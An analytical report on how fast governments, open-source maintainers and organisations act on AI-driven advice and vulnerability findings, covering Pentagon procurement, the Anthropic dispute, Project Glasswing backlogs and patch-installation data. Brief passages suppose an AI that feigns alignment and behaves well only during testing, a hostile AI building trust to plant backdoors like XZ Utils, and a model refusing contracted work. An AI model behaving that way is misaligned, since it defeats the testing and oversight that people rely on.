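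In March 2025 the defense secretary made a purchasing route designed for software the preferred one for all software in weapons, and in November the Pentagon published a strategy for speeding up purchases generally. GAO found in both 2024 and 2025 that the Pentagon had struggled to carry out earlier reforms with the same aim. In August 2023 the Pentagon also promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had reportedly fielded hundreds.

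Buying systems that companies already sell is much quicker than developing new ones. The May 2026 agreements covered models that the seven companies had already built, so the Pentagon did not have to develop anything.

Ukraine shows that war can speed up how a military buys and approves new technology. Volunteers and soldiers had built Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield, before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Units used it in combat for about a year before the government formally adopted it in February 2023. That April the government opened Brave1, a programme that connects weapon makers with funding and military testers. By 2025 Ukrainian units could order drones directly from an online marketplace, partly with points they earned for confirmed hits.

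Much of this speed comes from quick, reliable feedback. A unit learns within days whether a drone flies and hits its target, and a maker whose drones fail loses orders. Strategic advice from an AI can't be tested this quickly. War also gives governments an immediate reason to skip approval steps, because soldiers are under attack while they wait for equipment. A peacetime government whose only evidence of danger is an AI's warning will find it harder to skip them.

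### Delays with a purpose

Some military approvals are slow because testers look for tasks on which a model fails and for hidden behaviour that its maker or an intruder might have planted. Without this testing, a pilot could be the first person to discover that an AI confuses two types of aircraft. Testing is also one of the few protections against an AI that only appears to be aligned, although such an AI might behave well throughout the tests.

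Commanders have their own reason to want evidence of an AI's reliability. Under the laws of war, they can be criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent. No court can punish an AI, so responsibility for an unlawful strike that an AI recommended will fall on people. A commander can't reasonably accept that responsibility without knowing roughly how often the AI is wrong and in what conditions.

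The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent. The directive doesn't cover cyber tools, and an AI that only gives advice isn't a weapon, so the directive would not delay repairs to the water plants' software. It would probably apply to Critch's network of electromagnetic emitters if they could fire at suspected rogue AIs without an operator's decision. Few people would want officials to skip the review in that case.

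The government can reduce delays from testing without dropping useful tests. If a developer gives testers a model before its release, the testers can finish by the time anyone needs it. They can also test the parts of a system separately while lawyers work on the contract. The government can't safely assume that an AI is reliable because its advice is urgent.

### When the government and its supplier fall out

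A government can finish all these steps and still lose the use of its AI. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment of Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means to change or shut down a model once the military was running it.

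Amodei said the restrictions reflected a judgement about what Claude could do reliably. In that sense they were safety advice from the people who knew the AI best. Pentagon officials saw them as an attempt to gain a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had told the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, but a general could reasonably object to having to call the company for permission during a battle.

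On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Seventy-three minutes before the deadline, the president ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

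Many civilian agencies obeyed by cutting off Anthropic within about a week, whereas the company had needed 18 months to get its facility clearance. GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI platform the same day, and the government's personnel office blocked access. A day later, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to authorise a Claude model. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access by the end of the following week.

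Hegseth also told every company that did business with the military to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a firm that sold pump controllers to army bases and towns from using Claude to find flaws in either group's controllers. The judge later found that Hegseth had no legal power to issue the order.

The Pentagon needed more time to remove Anthropic's models from its own systems, and the president gave it six months because Anthropic was one of the few AI companies with permission to operate in classified settings (Ma, 2026). Anthropic promised to keep supplying its models during the transition. A memo in early March allowed exemptions for critical work with no viable alternative (Reuters, *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says*, 2026). The removal deadline moved from August 27 to September 2, and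 then to September 29 after the Pentagon issued a nearly identical memo in April and restarted the 180-day period (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Meanwhile, the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which is especially good at finding software flaws. Anthropic announced it on April 7. Within ten days Amodei was discussing collaboration with senior White House officials, and the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use the model, according to press reports the judge cited. At least some agencies thus regained access to the most relevant AI about seven weeks after the president had banned its maker. A strong enough need can evidently shorten political disputes as well as procurement.

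Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August a judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views, and noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic, whatever its motives, would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

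Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court relied partly on Anthropic's ability to train the model and supply updates. Updating Claude means replacing the whole model, and the Pentagon tests each replacement, so the danger is that a future model with an unwelcome restriction will pass those tests. This is a reasonable fear about any supplier. An aligned AI may make the problem more common, because an AI that reliably follows its developer's rules will sometimes refuse a customer.

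The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing.

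Suppliers can cut off governments too. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after an internal review supported parts of a Guardian report on mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft could do this because the services ran on its own computers, whereas Anthropic could not do the same to models on the Pentagon's systems. A government that hosts a model itself is protected from a sudden cut-off, but its model will become outdated if the supplier stops sending new ones. A second approved supplier protects against both problems, and the Pentagon now has several. A small agency that took two years to approve its first AI would find it hard to approve a second.

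## From a flaw found by AI to a published fix

An AI developer can avoid government purchasing by running the AI itself and sending the results to whoever is responsible for the software. Anthropic has done this on a large scale since April 7, 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing. About 50 partner organisations looked for flaws in their own software using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic itself searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. The aim, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), is to secure the most critical software before attackers have models this capable.

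Glasswing is the closest thing so far to a test of what happens when an AI makes thousands of security recommendations at once, though nobody set it up to measure how fast institutions act. It should be an easy case, because the recipients can check many of the reports by running an exploit, they generally want their software to be secure, and no legislature has to vote. But many of the maintainers are volunteers, and nobody has told them that a catastrophe is months away.

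### How a finding becomes a fix

A finding starts as a candidate, a crash or suspected flaw that Claude has found and no person has checked. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and writes a report, which goes privately to the maintainer. The maintainer decides whether the flaw is real, whether it matters and how to fix it. After the maintainer publishes a patch, Anthropic normally waits about 45 days before revealing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. If no patch appears, Anthropic normally reveals the details after 90 days.

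The public notice usually carries a CVE number, a shared label for the flaw. The US standards agency NIST adds details such as severity to published CVEs. In 2025 its analysts processed nearly 42,000 of them, about 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* reports that since April 2026 they have prioritized flaws that attackers are known to have used and flaws in federal or critical software, and have no schedule for the rest.

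Some findings skip a step. Some maintainers ask Anthropic to send everything unchecked, and some repair a flaw without announcing it.

### Counting the fixes

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to 680 projects. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, patched 629 of the flaws.

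A week later Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, published a much harsher account, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He worked from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries, including 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) breaks down the rest: 4,866 reported to maintainers and awaiting a fix, 193 not yet reported, and 217 marked fixed. Garrity compared the 217 marked fixed with all 37,966 candidates and called the result a staggering failure.

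The share fixed depends heavily on which numbers one divides:

| Fixes counted | Compared with | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 7,349 ledger entries | 3.0% |
| 217 marked fixed in the ledger | 5,083 ledger entries already reported | 4.3% |
| 629 patched, on the dashboard | 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 629 patched, on the dashboard | 5,087 reported findings | 12.4% |

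A rate based on all the candidates is a poor measure of how maintainers perform, because Anthropic had not told maintainers about 87% of them. It is a fair measure of the whole process, including Anthropic's own delays, but many of the unchecked candidates may be false alarms or duplicates.

The ledger and the dashboard almost agree on how many findings Anthropic has reported, but they differ on how many of those now have patches. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compared the two and noted that VulnCheck had used the lower figure. Anthropic withholds details for some weeks after a patch, which could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already found 421 patches on the dashboard in early September, and most of those should have reached the ledger by November. The ledger is therefore probably incomplete.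 VulnCheck's own research supports this, since Garrity has traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and maintainers usually publish a CVE when they have a fix. Garrity also claimed that maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws between September and November, but using the dashboard for both dates gives 208.

Garrity also misreads the rise in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600 in two months, as evidence that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic delays reporting them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Claude had found the same flaws repeatedly, and Anthropic had sent many of the repeats to maintainers before noticing, which wasted some of the maintainers' time. The repeats also suggest that the 37,966 candidates represent considerably fewer separate flaws.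 Garrity has better evidence for his worry about delay in the 18 flaws he found in the ledger in September, which maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

So VulnCheck's headline number is too low, but the dashboard's 12.4% isn't a good measure of speed either, because it mixes reports from last week with reports from last spring. A better test is to look only at the 1,596 reports Anthropic had sent maintainers by May 22. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, only 39% of the reports had a known fix 164 days later. The true share with a known fix is presumably lower, because some of the patches must have been for later reports. However, Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes, and some of the 1,596 reports may have been duplicates, so the share of flaws actually fixed could be higher. Still, 164 days would use up most or all of the four-to-seven-month lead that closed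 models have in hacking.

### The backlog

Tuskira (2026), which sells tools for managing security findings, studied the first 63 days of Anthropic's reports, up to May 22. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* summarises the results. Each day, maintainers received reports of about 25 verified flaws and made about 1.5 credited repairs. Half of the acknowledgements came within roughly five hours.

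This is a vendor's study of a problem that the vendor sells a solution to, and the word "verified" is too generous. Anthropic wrote in May that it had sent maintainers 1,129 findings without checking them. If the total of 1,596 includes those, as the November total does, outside firms had verified only about seven a day. The arithmetic of the backlog is sound, though, and the November dashboard makes it possible to extend it:

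| | First 63 days | May 22 to November 2 (164 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per day | 25.3 | 21.3 |
| Known fixes per day | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Reports for each fix | 16.5 | 6.6 |
| Reports without a known fix at the end | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Time to clear them at that rate, with no new reports | 2.7 years | 3.8 years |

The pace of fixes roughly doubled, partly because maintainers had had longer to work on the early reports. But the number of reports without a known fix tripled. To keep that number from growing, maintainers would have to fix flaws more than six times as fast as they did over the summer and autumn. The later column slightly understates their workload, because Anthropic had removed duplicate reports from its November totals and maintainers had to read the duplicates too.

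The quick acknowledgements suggest that doubt about the reports did not delay most maintainers, at least in the spring. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives 1,451 acknowledgements for the 1,596 reports in May, or 91%. By November the share had fallen to 71%. Some of those reports were only days old, but the drop is also consistent with maintainers no longer having time to answer.

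Another backlog has built up before findings reach the maintainers. Between May and November, Claude added about 91 candidates a day and the outside firms reviewed about 27. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the others were duplicates or flaws that maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says many are real flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

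Anthropic wrote in May that severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That average can only include patched flaws, which at the time were 75 of the 530 severe flaws Anthropic had reported, so it makes patching look much faster than the backlog implies.

### Whether the findings are real

Anthropic puts its true-positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that are real, at 94.2%. VulnCheck doubts this because the ledger contains many duplicates and withdrawals. These don't contradict the rate, because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. But that makes the rate less useful to maintainers deciding whether a report is worth their time. The rate also covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms have reviewed, and they prioritized the ones that looked most severe.

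The best-documented second opinion comes from curl, a data-transfer tool built into much of the internet's software. In May its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, examined five flaws that Mythos had supposedly confirmed and accepted one, at low severity. On November 5 the project received 45 more reports from Anthropic. A few days later, VulnCheck wrote that curl had published 34 of them, and that it had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the final verdict on all 45: five were low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three described things that weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described.

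The results give some support to both Anthropic and its critics. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described something that needed fixing, which is close to Anthropic's own rate. Only 11% described a vulnerability by curl's standards, which the project had recently raised. Many AI findings depend on a combination of settings that nobody is likely to use. Stenberg considers the reports good but far too long, with far too many bugs labeled as vulnerabilities.

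More severe findings seem to be valid more often. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a check of 97 findings that an early version of Anthropic's scanner had rated high or critical. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for reporting, 11 were real but duplicates, and one was invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, called AI reports from 18 months earlier "appalling" but found Anthropic's as good as people's, and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports that came with a working exploit.

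Claude is worse at judging severity. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A maintainer can't use the rating to decide what to read first if nearly every report is rated high or critical. But the maintainers' ratings may be too low. Atkinson points out that Mythos is unusually good at chaining several minor flaws into one serious attack, which a maintainer who rates each flaw separately will miss.

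### Who does the checking

In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans a project's code and sends Claude's reports to the maintainers without human review. Anthropic had concluded that it could not find enough people to validate every finding. Projects must apply, and the service is intended for teams that already keep up with reports of severe flaws. Anthropic doesn't impose the 90-day deadline on unvalidated findings, and a project can pause the reports.

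By the time the scanner launched, Anthropic had already sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive every finding. By November, the dashboard total for such reports was 3,225, after Anthropic had removed duplicates and some findings it had withdrawn.

The maintainer who checks a report is usually also the person who would write the patch, so checking reports leaves less time for fixing flaws. An outside reviewer who rejects a bad report saves the maintainer that time. There is still a good argument for sending reports without review, because maintainers know their code better than any outside firm, and a report protects nobody while it waits for review at Anthropic.

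curl has tried several ways of coping. It ended its paid rewards for reports in January 2026. For the whole of July its maintainers refused to accept any vulnerability reports, and Stenberg describes their relief within days. They had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, but no worried company signed up. By November they had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (2026). Since October 26 the project has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, hoping that outsiders will share the work. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws before users get the fix.

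The same overworked team moved much faster on a serious flaw. On September 15 Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The maintainers confirmed it within hours, brought their next release forward by two weeks, and published the fix on October 14, 29 days after the report. Part of that delay was deliberate, because they did not want a rushed release to break something else. A count of unfixed reports therefore overstates the danger if maintainers deal with the worst flaws first, as curl's did. It is less clear that a project with one volunteer could have done the same, or that curl's team could manage ten such flaws at once.

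Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The company has begun to offer money instead, including a $35 million fund for open-source security that it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). If the whole fund went to the November backlog, it would provide about $7,900 per unfixed report, which would pay for a good deal of engineering. Finding people who understand each project well enough to change its code safely would probably take longer than finding the money.

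### Companies that repair their own code

The dashboard covers only the open-source projects that Anthropic scans, not the private repairs of Anthropic's partners, who had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month of the launch. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find two versions before. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other partners' flaws remain open.

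Microsoft, another partner, publishes its fixes every month. The Record's *Microsoft’s massive Patch Tuesday releases continue as AI reshapes bug discovery* reports 137 fixes in May 2026, 206 in June, 622 in July and 419 in August. CyberScoop reports 974 in September. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that the company fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year. The six-month total is more than 3,700 fixes, about six times the number Anthropic knew of for all the open-source flaws it had reported. Microsoft attributes the growth to AI, and CyberScoop (2026) describes an in-house system, MDASH, that the company uses to find and address flaws.

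Microsoft reports how many flaws it has fixed but not how many it has found, so its backlog could be growing too. But its figures do show that an institution can increase its output of patches about tenfold between spring and autumn. Microsoft pays its engineers, owns the code, can order a team to drop other work, and already had a monthly release that customers expect. A volunteer maintainer may have none of these advantages. Customers still have to install what Microsoft publishes, and 1,400 fixes in one month is a lot to test.

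Organisations, even smaller ones, seem to fix flaws faster when they own the code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes repairs, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. Anthropic thinks this was so much faster than the open-source work mainly because the companies were fixing their own code. The figures don't show how serious the vulnerabilities were, and companies may well have started with the easy ones.

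How soon a patch exists for the water plants could depend on this difference. A large vendor that wrote its own control software could probably produce one in weeks. But industrial products also contain open-source parts, and a vendor that uses them may have to wait for the maintainers to fix a flaw or repair the code itself. For example, two of the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard concern open62541, an open-source library that industrial machines use to exchange data.

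### Patches written by AI

If writing patches were the main cause of delay, AI could remove much of that delay. The best controlled evidence comes from the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Seven teams' systems had to find and repair flaws in 54 million lines of code without human help. Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had planted and, by DARPA's count, patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws beyond those planted, and patched 11. Each completed task cost about $152 on average.

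The systems repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found and 61% of the real ones. These systems date from 2025, and today's models are far stronger. But a competition can only check that a patch stops the attack and that the program still passes its tests. A maintainer also wants to know whether the patch fixes the underlying mistake, whether it causes failures on unusual devices that the tests don't cover, and whether someone will understand the code in ten years.

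Google DeepMind's CodeMender has faced that harder standard. Google reported in October 2025 that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months, after Google's own researchers had reviewed each one. That figure counts only accepted fixes, so it doesn't give an acceptance rate. CodeMender can also rewrite code to rule out a whole class of flaws, as Google had it do for libwebp, an image library in which attackers had exploited a flaw in 2023. OpenAI's Aardvark, which TechInformed's *Anthropic adds AI vulnerability scanning to Claude Code* dates to late 2025, also attaches a proposed patch to each flaw for a person to review. OpenAI reported that Aardvark detected 92% of the flaws in a set of test projects, but that figure measures only how well it finds flaws, not how well it fixes them.

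curl's experience is more recent, though less precise. Many of the 45 November reports came with a suggested patch. Stenberg found a few of them almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. When he published his account, 11 of the 41 genuine problems were still open. Elsewhere Stenberg encourages people to send patches even when they are imperfect, since one that gets 80% of the way still saves work.

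Careful preparation may matter more than who writes the code. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted project that checks every finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. That share is more than six times what Anthropic's dashboard shows, though Cornelißen has an obvious interest in the comparison and the 15 projects may be unusually responsive. His method limits how many flaws he can report, so it would not have got through 37,966 candidates any faster, but it would have spared maintainers many of the bad ones.

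Better models will probably write patches that need fewer corrections, and could check one another's work. Maintainers would still have a reason to read the code before accepting it, because the contributor could be malicious. In 2024 an engineer discovered, largely by luck, a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used across Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan had hidden it there after contributing useful work for more than two years and becoming one of the project's maintainers. A hostile AI could build up the same record of contributions across hundreds of projects in an afternoon.

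## From a published fix to a protected organisation

After the vendor publishes a patch for the water plants' software, all 10,000 plants still have to install it. Many attackers count on organisations being slow to do so. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers the year to October 2025, found that 31% of breaches started with a software flaw, more than started with stolen passwords.

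### What each organisation has to do

First, someone at the plant has to learn that the patch exists. A large company runs scanners that check its machines against databases of known flaws. A small utility may depend on an email from its supplier, which may be addressed to an engineer who has retired.

Then someone has to find every affected machine, which is hardest when the flaw is in a component hidden inside other products. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library that a vast number of Java programs contain. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours dealing with it, according to the government's Cyber Safety Review Board.

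Staff next test the patch on a spare machine, because it may stop other software from working. They agree a time when the system can be off, make a backup, install the patch and restart. Afterwards they should check that it worked, since a computer with the corrected file can keep running the old code until somebody restarts it. They should also look for intruders, because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who has already got in.

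An AI could do much of this. It could read every notice, match it against the plant's equipment and run the tests overnight. A plant could even let an AI agent install the patches, but the manager would then have to trust it to control the machines, which takes much more trust than accepting its advice. The plant would also still have to stop its pumps while the patches were installed.

### How long installation takes

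Organisations have most reason to fix the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, because attackers have already exploited them. Verizon measured how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with these flaws, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* reports the results. The organisations fully remediated 26% of the flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for full remediation rose from 32 days to 43, and the median number of these flaws an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16.

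The 43-day median must cover only the 26% of cases that organisations finished, because the other 74% have no finishing date. Organisations had therefore completely removed a flaw within 43 days of detecting it in only about 13% of cases, which is half of 26%.

Both numbers may make 2025 look slightly worse than it was. An organisation that detected a flaw in October had only a few weeks to remove it before the study period ended. The 32-day median from the previous year's edition, summarised by ASIS International (2025), was for edge devices such as firewalls, so the rise to 43 days may partly reflect a change in the equipment Verizon counted.

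Full remediation is also a demanding standard. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion records, each tracking one flaw on one machine. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) reports that the company's customers closed 91% of these cases in the 2025 cycle. An organisation that patches 90 of its 100 affected machines and never finds the other ten has closed 90% of its cases but has not fully remediated the flaw. If each machine had an independent 91% chance of getting the patch, an organisation with 14 affected machines would patch all of them only about 27% of the time. The 26% is more relevant for an attacker who needs one way into a particular organisation, while the 91% is more relevant for a worm that needs many machines to spread.

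Qualys also tracked how many cases remained open at intervals after CISA added a flaw to its catalogue. The result, called a survival curve, includes cases that nobody ever closes. The last column below gives the share that would remain open if the number of open cases halved every 43 days, as assumed earlier for the water plants.

| Days after CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2024 cycle | Still open, 2025 cycle | If the open share halved every 43 days |
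|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% | 89.3% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% | 63.7% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% | 5.3% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% | 0.3% |

In practice, installation is much faster at first than the 43-day assumption implies, and far slower later. In 2025 the open share was halving about every 22 days between the first week and the fourth, but only about every 230 days between the third month and the end of the year. At the pace of the last 12 weeks, halving would take more than two years. If each of the 10,000 water plants had one vulnerable controller, 28 would still be open after a year under the 43-day assumption, compared with 900 under the measured curve.

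Even 900 is probably too low. CISA listed some flaws late in the cycle, so Qualys had less time to observe them, which makes the end of the curve look slightly better than it should. More importantly, the data comes from organisations that pay for software to find their flaws. Qualys's customers include most of the Fortune 100 but are unlikely to include a town that can't afford a scanner.

### Why 2025 was worse

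Verizon and Qualys both blame the number of flaws. Qualys's head of threat research points out in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) that the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it stayed at nine days, while the number of cases grew by 78% in a year. He concludes that defenders worked as fast as before but had more cases than they could handle.

This is plausible, but the nine-day median can't establish it, because it covers only closed cases and so leaves out slow repairs that are still unfinished. The number of cases also exaggerates the growth in work, because one monthly Windows update can close dozens of cases on the same computer. Similarly, the tenfold rise in Microsoft's monthly fixes during 2026 gave its customers much more changed code to test in each update, but not ten times as many updates to install.

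Verizon suggests that the data may reveal a "speed of light" for remediation, a limit that organisations can't exceed. In all four years of the data, they closed only about 30% to 40% of cases in the first week. Qualys pools the machines of all its customers, so some of them must have done better than 40% in the best year, although Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, takes the figure to describe the best security teams (runZero, 2026). Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, an older study, found a group of top performers that removed flaws at three times the standard rate. If there is a limit, it probably comes from today's methods. Qualys, which sells software for automating the work, thinks so too.

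### How soon attackers arrive

CISA lists a flaw only after somebody has exploited it, so on every day of that survival curve at least one attacker already knows how to use the flaw. The warning defenders get has to be measured from the day the flaw becomes public. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June 2026. Attackers had exploited 23% of them by the day of publication and another 15% within the next 31 days. They first exploited a further 32% between a month and a year after publication, and the remaining 30% more than a year after.

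The median delay before the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026). An organisation that finished patching in 43 days would therefore have been ahead of the first known attack on more than half of these flaws. Very few organisations finish that quickly. The last 9% of machines are also more dangerous than they look, because attackers start exploiting some flaws a year after most people have patched them.

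Qualys cites a much more alarming number from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which put the average time to exploitation in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that attackers struck a week before the patch came out. A few extreme cases can lower this average a lot. Attackers used one flaw in the Windows kernel 182 days before its disclosure, and it would take nine flaws exploited 20 days after disclosure to bring the average back to about zero. Publication dates can also mislead. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity explains that some vendors had published a warning before the flaw received its CVE number, so users had more notice than the dates suggest.

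With the water plants, the defenders' AI finds the flaw first and the danger begins when the patch reveals it, so flaws that attackers exploit before anyone else knows about them are a poor guide to what would happen. Qualys compared the date of the first attack on 52 prominent flaws with the average time organisations took to patch them. For 88% of the flaws, the first attack came before the average organisation had patched, but 29 had been exploited by the day of disclosure, when no organisation could have been ready. The average organisation was too slow for about 17 of the other 23. One of these was a flaw in WebLogic, an Oracle product that runs business applications. Attackers first used it 71 days after disclosure, and organisations took 242 days on average to remove it.

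That sample includes only flaws that somebody exploited, most of them famous. It leaves out the many thousands of flaws that organisations patched late or never patched, without consequence.

### Whether choosing well is enough

Attackers never exploit most flaws, so an organisation might be safe if it patched the right ones. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of the number published in the same six months. Qualys uses a stricter test. Of the 48,172 flaws disclosed in 2025, it found 357 (0.74%) that were remotely exploitable, had working attack code and were being used by attackers. A team that knew in advance which 357 these were could patch the others later. Beardsley argues that organisations have to prioritise this way because they can't keep up with every flaw that becomes public.

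Nearly a third of the 495 flaws were more than a year old, so the 1.4% isn't the chance that a new flaw will be exploited. The ratio also falls when people publish more flaws, even if attackers are just as active. It was 1.9% a year earlier, but attackers have not become less active since then. They started exploiting 495 flaws in six months, compared with 884 in the whole of 2025. Qualys's share has stayed below 1% since 2022, while the number of exploited flaws it counts each year has nearly tripled, from 131 to 357.

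A more serious objection is that the low share may depend on how much labour attackers have. Writing a reliable exploit used to take an expert days or weeks, so criminals developed a few and reused them against as many victims as possible. Defenders could learn which flaws those exploits used and concentrate on them. But Epoch AI reported that turning a Firefox fix into a working attack cost about $1,000. At that price, an attacker can look at what software a particular water plant runs and have an exploit made for it. The plant's manager may have given the flaw it uses a low priority because nobody had ever exploited it.

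There was little sign of this by the middle of 2026. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same proportion as for other flaws. Garrity thinks that, for now, frontier AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. But VulnCheck's data stop at the end of June, the month GLM-5.2 came out, so they are weak evidence of what happens when criminals can download a capable hacking model and remove its safeguards.

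Making exploits easier to write would not make every flaw dangerous. An exploit for one of the curl flaws that need unusual settings would be of little use to an attacker, however easy it was to write. Ranking flaws will therefore still help, but managers will need to switch to ranking them by whether an attacker could reach the flaw from the internet and what control it would give. They can judge both from the system's design, even if no one has exploited the flaw yet.

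### A fix that organisations did not install

In 2017 many organisations failed to install a Windows fix in time, even though Microsoft had given it the highest severity rating. Microsoft published the fix, for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files, on March 14. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, an exploit for that flaw which the US National Security Agency had developed. On May 12, 59 days after the fix, somebody released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread and encrypted each victim's files for ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

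Britain's National Health Service was among the victims. The attack disrupted about a third of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run its hospitals and ambulances, and hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments, according to the National Audit Office. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available for two months. Early press coverage had blamed Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported.

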